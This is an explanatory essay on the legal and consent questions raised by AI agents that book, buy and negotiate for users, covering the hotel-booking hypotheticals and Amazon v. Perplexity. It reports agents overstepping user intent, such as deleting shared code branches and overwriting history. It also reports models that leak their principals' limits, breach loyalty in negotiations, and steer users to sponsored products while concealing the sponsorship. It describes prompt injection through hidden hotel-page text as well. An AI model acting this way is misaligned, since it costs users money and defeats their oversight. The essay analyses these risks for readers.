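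Suppose a hotel sells rooms through an AI agent. A customer's AI agent writes that it accepts "$900 for the whole stay", although the price is $900 a night, and the hotel's agent confirms the booking at the nightly rate. Nobody at the hotel or the developer knew about the misunderstanding, so a test based on what the programmer knew might not help the customer. Under Mance's test she would have a good case, because any hotelier who read the messages would have seen the mistake. Mance's test gives traders less certainty but better suits software whose programmers cannot foresee the deals it makes.

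The UN trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has since written rules that expressly cover both kinds of software. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, with a guide for countries that want to enact it. Under the model law, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising outcome is not a reason to deny that attribution. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

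Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action, but only if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is optional because some participants in the drafting thought that existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. UNCITRAL also considered a general rule for determining what a party knows when software acts for it, but left this to judges. The disagreement in *Quoine* could therefore recur in a country that adopts the Model Law.

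In 2025, the European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on digital assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms that businesses could put in their own agreements.

There is no known ruling from 2025 or 2026 on whether a contract made by a generative AI agent binds its user. The most prominent recent American case, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, concerned computer access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under two computer-access statutes over shopping by Perplexity's Comet browser. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that retailers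 can still try to enforce their website terms through contract claims. So for now, the older law is the best guide to how a court would treat an AI agent's purchase.

### A $3,000 hotel room

Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, says an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" could make a far more expensive booking than the user expected. Suppose a traveller gives her AI agent this instruction for a three-night trip, expecting to pay about $250 a night, or $750 in total. She has given it standing authority to use her credit card. It books a suite at a non-refundable rate of $1,000 a night. The hotel described the suite accurately and charged its usual price. The traveller learns about the booking from an email confirming a charge of $3,000.

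The lack of a human reader does not invalidate the booking, so she needs another argument. She might first argue that the AI agent lacked actual authority to make it. She named no price, so the question is what her instruction implied. With a human assistant, a court would ask whether the assistant reasonably believed that she would accept this booking. With software, it could ask what a careful assistant would have concluded from the same information. If the AI agent's memory showed that she usually paid between $200 and $300, and well-reviewed hotels nearby had rooms for $280, a careful assistant would have booked one of those or asked her first. If a large event had pushed every decent hotel above $900, the suite might be within her instruction, although the non-refundable rate would still be hard to justify.

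Even if the AI agent had no actual authority, the traveller probably can't get out of the booking on that ground. A court that saw the agent as her tool would treat the booking as hers. A court that applied agency law would consider whether the agent had apparent authority, which depends on what she led the hotel to believe. She let the software use her name and card, and the hotel received what looked like an ordinary booking from a paying guest.

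This doesn't quite fit the doctrine, because a hotel that thinks a person filled in the form has no belief about an agent's authority. A court could instead use estoppel, which can stop people from denying an impression they created and someone else relied on. It would be odd if the traveller were better off because the hotel mistook her software for her.

Her next argument is mistake. American courts may undo a contract for one side's mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake seriously affects the bargain and the mistaken party did not bear the risk of it. She must also show that the hotel caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (grossly unfair). The hotel sells suites at $1,000 a night, so nothing about the booking would have alerted it. A court might also decide that she took the risk by leaving the price open. Article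 8 of the Model Law would not help her either, because even if she could not have expected the booking, the hotel had no reason to know that. She would have a much better case if the AI agent had booked 300 nights, because a booking that long would have given the hotel reason to suspect a mistake.

She should also be careful not to ratify the booking, which she would do by checking in after learning the facts. That would bind her even if the booking does not bind her now. Ratification covers the whole deal, so she can't keep the suite and pay $750 for it. Writing to the hotel at once to reject the booking preserves her other arguments, but it does not cancel a contract that already binds her.

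Under the error-correction rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the error, follow instructions to return or destroy what she received, and have taken no benefit from it. Sellers cannot exclude this rule in their terms, but they can avoid its effects by adding a confirmation screen.

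The Act's rule could have protected the traveller if she had typed "30" nights instead of "3" into the hotel's own website and the site had charged her card without a confirmation screen. It does not cover errors made by her own AI agent. The drafters' comment limits the rule to individuals' errors and leaves an electronic agent's errors to the law of mistake or to any security procedure the parties have agreed on. If New York law governs the booking, the rule may not apply at all.

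So the traveller probably owes the hotel $3,000. She would probably be no better off in the European Union. Consumers there can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from a hotel booking for specific dates.

She may have a claim against the company that runs her AI agent. Stern and Greenwood argue that such a company could be the customer's legal agent, depending on the company's terms and how the customer set up the software. It would then owe her a legal agent's duties, and she could try to recover the extra cost from it. Some companies might accept this role to win customers' trust, while others would write their terms to avoid it.

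In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Congress about AI agents that shop for consumers. It would require large platforms to admit registered AI agents and would require those agents to follow their users' instructions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it does not address when an AI agent can bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent acts without authority.

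### A hidden cap and a hidden instruction

Suppose the traveller had set a limit of $400 a night in the app, and the AI agent exceeded it. Booking the suite was clearly outside the agent's actual authority. But the hotel could not see the limit, so the traveller's position against the hotel hardly changes, just as the bar owner had to pay for whiskey that her manager ordered above a private limit. Australian law follows the same principle, according to Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026).

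The cap does improve her claim against the company behind the AI agent. Without it, the company could argue that "good" was vague and that the suite was certainly good, but now it has to explain why its software spent $1,000 a night when the setting allowed $400. If the app had sent the limit to the hotel with the booking, the hotel's position would also have been weaker, because it could not reasonably have believed the agent was free to spend more.

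Suppose instead that there was no cap, but the hotel's page contained text, hidden from human readers, telling AI agents to choose the most expensive non-refundable room. This is called "prompt injection", an attack that exploits language models' occasional failure to distinguish their user's instructions from text they find on a page. If the hotel planted the text, the traveller should be able to get out of the contract, because the hotel caused the mistake and knew about it. She may also have a claim for fraud. Under the Model Law, the hotel could hardly argue that it thought she expected the booking.

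Her case is harder if a stranger planted the text, for instance in a guest review, without the hotel's knowledge. Article 8 covers interference by third parties, but she would still have to show that the hotel should have known. The majority in *Quoine* considered a similar situation, in which one person's lie leads a buyer to accept an innocent seller's offer, and could not see how the lie would undo the contract. Mance's test might lead to a different result, since a reasonable hotelier who learned what had happened would see that the traveller had never wanted the suite. The hotel could also lose relatively little by cancelling if it still had time to resell the room.

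Ordinary salesmanship aimed at software falls between these cases. A hotel may write its page so that AI agents rank it highly, just as it chooses flattering photographs for people. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the line between persuasion and interference to be hard to police. One workable distinction is between text that describes the room, which the AI agent can compare with other offers, and text that is disguised as an instruction from the user.

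### Getting the money back

If the hotel won't refund the charge, the traveller's bank may not have to refund it either. American law mainly protects customers against unauthorised payments, and a payment made by a customer's own AI agent may not count as unauthorised.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if another person uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. If a thief had booked the suite, the traveller would lose at most $50. But her own AI agent booked it, so the bank can point out that she gave the agent the card. The bank can also argue that nobody but the cardholder used the card, because software is not a person.

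In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama appeals court considered a hidden cap set for a human agent. Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit did not apply, because Martin had voluntarily let the associate use the card. By the same reasoning, a traveller who connects her card to an AI agent would owe the whole $3,000 even if she had set a cap. Cardholders can also dispute billing errors, such as a charge for something the seller never delivered, but this hotel is ready to provide the room it sold.

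The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for no more than $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a customer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose everything taken afterwards. However, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person was no longer allowed to make transfers.

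Sharing a password with an AI agent can therefore be risky. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person who received the password, the customer may have no protection when the agent pays the wrong amount. Disconnecting the agent in its app may not restore the protection, because the law requires the customer to notify the bank.

In 2021, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the view that a customer whom a thief tricks into revealing a password has not given it to the thief in the sense of this exception. A payment that results from a planted instruction falls somewhere in between, because the stranger never receives the password but steers software to which the customer did give it. The National Law Review lists liability for an AI agent's unauthorised purchases as an open legal issue.

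Payment companies are trying to prevent some of these disputes by recording what the user authorised. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that technology companies have relied on new payment protocols, including Google's, to add shopping to their AI products. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records. The user's device signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether someone has since altered it.

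If the user is present at the checkout, she signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs a mandate in advance that sets the conditions. The traveller's mandate could specify three nights in New York at a refundable rate of no more than $400 a night. The hotel's software could check the booking against the mandate and refuse to sell the suite.

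The card networks have developed related tools. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular AI agent and within the limits the user has set. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, has AI agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell approved agents from other automated traffic. These tools should also reduce the need to give an AI agent a reusable card number or password.

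A signed mandate would be strong evidence in court, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act expressly allows security procedures as proof of who was behind an electronic record. But it can help either side. If the traveller's mandate had a limit of $400, the hotel could not reasonably claim it believed she would pay $1,000. If she had quickly approved a mandate for "a good hotel" at up to $5,000, the hotel could use her signature against her as proof that she had approved those terms, though not that she had understood them.

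## Whose consent does an AI agent need?

Contract law usually holds the traveller to a payment mandate, even if she signed it without much thought. Consent must meet stricter requirements where it is supposed to protect the person who gives it, as in medicine and data protection. An AI agent may also need permission from the other party, such as the owner of a website it uses. In 2026, American judges hearing Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity had to consider what a user's permission allows an agent to do when the website's owner objects.

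### Consent to actions nobody has foreseen

Medical ethics has the most detailed account of what consent requires. A patient must have the relevant information, understand it, and be able to decide without pressure and to change her mind. Her consent covers only what she agreed to. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in a worse state and operated on that one instead. He operated skilfully, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that he had needed her consent.

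Like a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient, an AI agent with standing authority often comes across something its user did not know about when the user isn't there to ask. The user's earlier consent may not cover the new situation. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill explained in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), people who consent to an action under one description may not consent to it under another, or to what follows from it.

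Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user had agreed to a clean-up, but may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

A person can consent to a whole class of actions without knowing each one in advance. Biobanks, for example, store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet, and American research rules let donors give "broad consent" to this if they are told what kinds of research may follow. A user could similarly consent to an AI agent's future actions if she knew what kinds of action it might take and how badly they could turn out. "Spend up to $150 a week on groceries at these two shops" meets both conditions, since the worst likely result is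 $150 of unwanted food a week. "Deal with my email" is too broad, because an agent could use an email account to reset passwords, resign from the user's job or end a friendship.

The comparison makes AI agents look somewhat better than they are. An ethics committee usually reviews research on stored tissue, but nobody independent reviews what an AI agent does with a user's inbox. People may also be pressured to consent. A shopper can choose not to install Muse, but an employee whose company connects an AI agent to every staff mailbox has little choice.

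Withdrawing consent only affects what the agent does next, since the user can't unsend an email. Withdrawal also depends on controls that work. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports on a suit over whether a setting that governs access to browsing history in Perplexity's browser is effective. If such a setting doesn't work as labeled, a user who turns it off withdraws her consent without effect and has no reason to check.

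### Approving a step, a plan or a limit

The traveller could supervise her AI agent in several ways. She could have it ask her before every step, such as opening a hotel's website or entering her card number. She could have it show her a plan, such as three refundable nights at a named hotel for $840, and carry it out once she agrees. Or she could give it standing authority to book any refundable room in New York under $400 a night.

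In theory, asking the user to approve each step comes closest to informed consent, because she sees the exact action just before it happens. But she may not understand a step out of context, and after dozens of requests she may stop reading them. A plan shows her the purpose and the total cost while she can still change both, but the AI agent writes it before it knows everything it will encounter. Standing authority lets the agent act while she is asleep, so it depends almost entirely on how good the limits are.

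The best evidence on how people handle these choices comes from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Most of the permission requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rejections of plans may partly reflect taste, but they show that users will push back when a question seems worth answering.

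In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

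An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check let through. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with this check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if the testers stopped reading the commands.

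O'Neill's problem with consent remains when the automated check does the approving. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17%, or about nine. According to Anthropic, it usually detected the danger in these cases but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the check accepted this as consent to overwrite the shared project's history.

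Many users have given Claude Code standing authority, and it is often very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. For 5% the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off entirely. Probably few of these users have thought through the worst that Claude Code could do under such a rule.

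Experience also changes how people supervise. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, which found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

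People may be learning when to trust the software and starting to watch for trouble instead of approving everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that part of the change may come from some users getting round to switching off the default settings, which required approval of every action. Interrupting an agent also works better for code than for shopping, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a non-refundable booking takes effect as soon as the hotel confirms it.

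On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Many users will now have given agents standing authority by leaving a setting alone, which is weak evidence that they wanted to. A better arrangement would set firm limits on routine actions and ask for approval only for the few that are expensive or hard to undo. The results on fatigue suggest that people would read requests more carefully if there were fewer.

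### Permission that a website can check

A user who gives an AI agent her password gives it access to everything the password opens. The website can't tell her apart from the agent, and she can only cut the agent off by changing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing password sharing with a method based on the technical standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

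Their system uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies and describes the AI agent. The third, the delegation token, links the two and records what the user allows the agent to do and for how long. Like payment mandates, the tokens carry digital signatures, so a website doesn't have to rely on the agent's word about what it is allowed to do. The traveller could give a particular agent a token that lets it book one room within her $400 limit and expires on Friday. If she changes her mind on Wednesday, she can revoke the token without changing her password.

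Such a token makes standing consent better informed, because she can see from its limits roughly how much can go wrong. The expiry date also helps, because people forget permissions they gave months ago. South, Marro and colleagues also suggest letting users describe limits in ordinary language. Software would translate these into exact rules for the users to check, and the website or another program would then enforce them.

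The token does not ensure that the agent chooses well. A bad hotel at $390 a night is within the limit, and so is one that the agent picked because of a planted instruction. The system also needs websites that accept the tokens and so agree to deal with AI agents, which some of the largest have not done.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. The user's browser then makes the request to Amazon. On the evidence before the appeals court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

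Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon could not easily enforce the ban because Perplexity chose not to use a "user-agent string" (a line of text sent to the website) that would have shown when the Assistant was active. The companies dispute whether Perplexity changed the string on purpose after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

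In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

An earlier decision by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, seemed to help Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and Facebook users had given it access to their accounts. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop, but the company continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the user blocked by the platform* (2026) explains that the court held in 2016 that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Under that rule,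 an outside company needs the consent of both the user and the platform.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco took this view on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, though she had indicated at a hearing that the case was close. She granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts until the case is decided. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the appeal.

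On 4 August, a panel of three judges set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, began with the wording of the federal act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. He read that word as referring to people and organisations, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers, and it decided that the user had. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but this did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

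Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, its users might have been guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress had wanted to expose shoppers to prosecution. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason as the federal one. The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whether Amazon's objection would have made such access unauthorised.

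The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The court assessed only Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far and did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. It also left open whether a company with more control over its AI agent could be the one accessing a website. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

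According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, AI agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay run a greater legal risk. This matters for newer products such as OpenAI's Dots, which run in the cloud and so do not need to send their requests to a website through a machine the user owns. A court could conclude that OpenAI, not the user, is accessing the website, even though the user's instruction and the clicks the website receives would be the same if the requests went through the user's computer. Where a program runs may be a sensible way to decide who accessed a computer, but it does little to settle whether the website owner's consent should have been required.

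In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Kieran McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision as an improvement on the district court's. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked what it means for Perplexity's customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might bring its claims against them. That would be a strange result for a decision meant to keep shoppers out of trouble. However, suing customers is bad for business, and blocking their accounts costs less.

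Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed tactics and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misdescribing to the Ninth Circuit what its own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, the district court could reach a different result without departing from the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

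Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers had agreed to. Constantin points out that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

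### Should a website be able to refuse?

Amazon's best argument is about security. In a letter to Perplexity before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights for Perplexity to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. If a stranger hijacks an AI agent and empties a customer's account, the customer will probably complain to Amazon first. Amazon's employees had also spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and Chesney found that this work had cost far more than $5,000.

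But the evidence of actual danger was thin. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery, but customers are normally free to choose a worse way to shop. Smith gave the complaint little weight because users who chose the Assistant might not blame Amazon for its shortcomings.

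Perplexity maintains that an AI agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. This has some merit. Amazon cannot stop a customer from giving her son her password so he can order batteries from her account, or at least it has never tried hard to. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, adds that hacking laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. It is also concerned about journalists and researchers who use such tools to study large platforms.

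The son, however, orders from one account, while Perplexity's Comet can act in many accounts at once. Amazon compares AI agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and accept it when a restaurant refuses to take part. But a delivery app resells the restaurant's meals under its own name, while Comet helps a customer use an account she already has. Which comparison fits better depends on how much the company behind the AI agent does, a question the Ninth Circuit left open.

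Amazon's stated reasons for its refusal are harder to accept because it has a competing AI agent. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising. Amazon denies that advertising is its real concern. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* mentions Amazon's experimental agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app. A shopper who may use only Amazon's AI agent on Amazon will find it harder to compare prices elsewhere.

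Amazon's demand that AI agents identify themselves is more reasonable than its demand that they stay away. Identification lets a website slow down a faulty agent, investigate fraud and ask for extra confirmation of an unusual order. But Amazon has used identification to block agents, so Perplexity would lose the whole market on that site if it identified its agent. A rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves would be fairer if it also limited the largest platforms' reasons for refusing them. Senator Warner's bill does roughly this by combining registration with a right of access. A small shop that can't afford to deal with automated traffic has a stronger claim than a large platform to refuse it altogether.

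### When the AI agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the traveller asks her AI agent only to book a room, and it finds a hotel that gives 10% off to members of its loyalty scheme. The agent creates an account in her name and ticks one box to accept the scheme's terms, which require members to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. It ticks another to let the hotel share her details with its marketing partners.

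The first box probably binds her in the United States. The statutes that let software make contracts do not exclude standard terms, and she chose software that can click. American courts usually ask whether the website gave reasonably clear notice of the terms and whether the customer clearly showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause partly because the website showed the notice of its terms in tiny grey print.

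It is unclear how that test applies when software reads the terms. An AI agent that processes a page's underlying text can read grey print as easily as a headline, along with forty pages of terms that no traveller would read. If a court treated what the agent had processed as something the traveller knew, she would lose a defence she would have had if she had booked the room herself. The court could avoid this by asking whether a human customer would have noticed the terms, which would be safer for consumers, at least until AI agents reliably warn their users about unusual clauses.

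A company that uses automated software can find it harder to claim that it didn't know a service's terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a web-hosting company used software to collect contact details every day from a register of internet addresses. Each answer came with terms restricting the use of the data for marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed to them, but the federal appeals court in New York held it to the terms because it knew about them and kept using the register. But the people running Verio knew the register's terms, while the traveller has never seen the loyalty scheme's.

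Breaking a website's terms can be expensive even if it isn't hacking. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of hiQ, which copied data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking statute, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, Amazon's customers accepted its Conditions of Use for themselves, not on Perplexity's behalf. Amazon would therefore need to show that Perplexity had also agreed to the conditions or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

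Amazon argues that an instruction to an AI agent should not override rules its customers agreed to. But those customers probably accepted the rules years ago without reading them, so in many cases instructing the agent will be the better-informed decision.

The second box, on sharing personal data, could have a different result in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a company that relies on consent must be able to prove it. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a box already ticked when the page loads is not valid consent to cookies, because nobody can tell whether the user noticed it. The hotel's box was empty until the agent ticked it, but the traveller knew no more about the data sharing than if the hotel had ticked the box itself.

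Her consent is therefore probably invalid unless she had given the AI agent specific instructions on such requests. The hotel may have had no way of knowing that software ticked the box, but data protection law can put that risk on the company because it protects the person whose data is at stake. Users could also give such instructions in advance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to respect data choices that users set in their browsers and send automatically. Until something like that exists, an AI agent should refuse optional data collection, because refusing doesn't require consent.

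### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent

Some of the parties an AI agent deals with are private individuals. Suppose a user's agent messages a man who is selling a sofa, agrees on a price and arranges to collect it on Saturday. The seller turns down another buyer and waits at home. The user is away for the weekend and has not yet read the messages. If the seller had known he was writing to software, he might have asked for a person to confirm or kept the other buyer waiting.

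The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty protects the seller of the sofa as well as the user. It does not help Amazon when an AI agent visits its website, because the agent is not interacting with a person there.

American rules are patchier. California prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. An AI agent probably does not break this law by merely failing to mention that it is an AI. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it if the consumer clearly asks. Lawmakers wrote that rule with companies' customer chatbots in mind, so it fits poorly when a customer's AI agent talks to a private seller.

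Agency law has long allowed a legal agent to conceal the principal's identity. A buyer for a famous collector may bid for a painting without naming the collector, who might otherwise have to pay more. A seller dealing with an AI shopping agent often knows the principal's name but not that software is writing the messages. The user may have a similar reason not to disclose this, since a seller who recognises an AI agent could raise the price or plant instructions to manipulate it. That is a fair reason to withhold the user's budget, but a poor one for letting the seller believe that a person has read his messages, because he may give up another sale if he believes that.

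American law sometimes also requires consent from the person an AI agent phones. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one to call their mobile. A plumber who advertises a mobile number has arguably agreed to calls about plumbing, but it is less clear that he has agreed to calls from an AI-generated voice.

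## Whose interests must an AI agent serve?

An AI agent can have its user's consent and the website's permission and still buy something that mainly benefits somebody else. Suppose a user asks a free shopping agent for a washing machine that costs less than $600 and fits a 24-inch-wide gap. Two machines would suit her equally well. One costs $500, and its seller pays the company behind the agent a 2% commission, or $10. The other costs $580 and earns the company 10%, or $58. The agent buys the second one. It has followed her instructions, but she has paid $80 more so that the company could earn an extra $48.

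She would have a good claim against a human buyer who did this. Lawyers disagree about whether agency law applies to software, but its duties fairly describe what she probably expected, and a bill in Congress would impose similar duties.

### What a loyal buyer owes

A human legal agent owes the principal fiduciary duties, which require someone in a position of trust to put another person's interests first. The strictest is loyalty, which requires a buyer to act for the principal's benefit and make no secret profit from the job. If a human buyer had pocketed the $58, he would normally have to hand it over to the principal even if the machine was worth $580, because she could rarely prove what he would have chosen without the payment. He could keep the money if she had agreed to the arrangement knowing all the important facts. A loyal shopping agent would therefore ignore commissions when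 it ranks the machines, unless the user had knowingly agreed otherwise. It would also keep her secrets, including that she is willing to pay $600.

Obedience means staying within the authority the principal gave and following her lawful instructions. If the only machine in stock is 25 inches wide, the agent has to ask her before buying it. If she lowers her limit to $550 halfway through the search, the old limit no longer applies. Care means working as competently as similar agents normally do, for example by checking the machine's measurements instead of trusting the headline. Disclosure means telling her what she would want to know, such as the commission and the $500 machine.

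An agent can breach several of these duties in one negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 language models that anyone can download on 1,435 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each model had a limit it must not go beyond, a range in which it had to ask its principal before agreeing, and facts it was supposed to keep private. The models reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of negotiations, depending on the model. Across all models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty.

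Liu also found that a simple program that bargained carefully won its principal 70% of the possible gain on average, but none of it once Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's limit. For example, if the principal would accept as little as $400 for a bicycle and the best obtainable price was $500, that sentence would lower the sale price from $470 to $400. The models revealed the limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. The best commercial agents may do much better, because most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Liu's simulated opponent exploited every slip, which is harsher than what AI negotiators do today. But a user who sees only that the bicycle sold for $400 can't tell that anything went wrong.

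The washing machine case involves a conflict of interest, which is harder to fix with a better model. Companies that build products on a language model give it a "system prompt", standing instructions that users normally do not see. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work with flights in *Just Ask for a Table*. When the system prompt gently hinted at a sponsor, ten open models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9% of the time on average, although it cost about twice as much. Two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

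The same researchers found that the rates fell to 1% and 0% when the user simply asked for a neutral comparison table first. This is encouraging for people who read recommendations before they buy, but less useful for someone who has given an agent standing authority, since she never sees a recommendation. A company determined to sell the more expensive flight could also write a firmer instruction. The OpenAI models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were old.

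### Shadow principals

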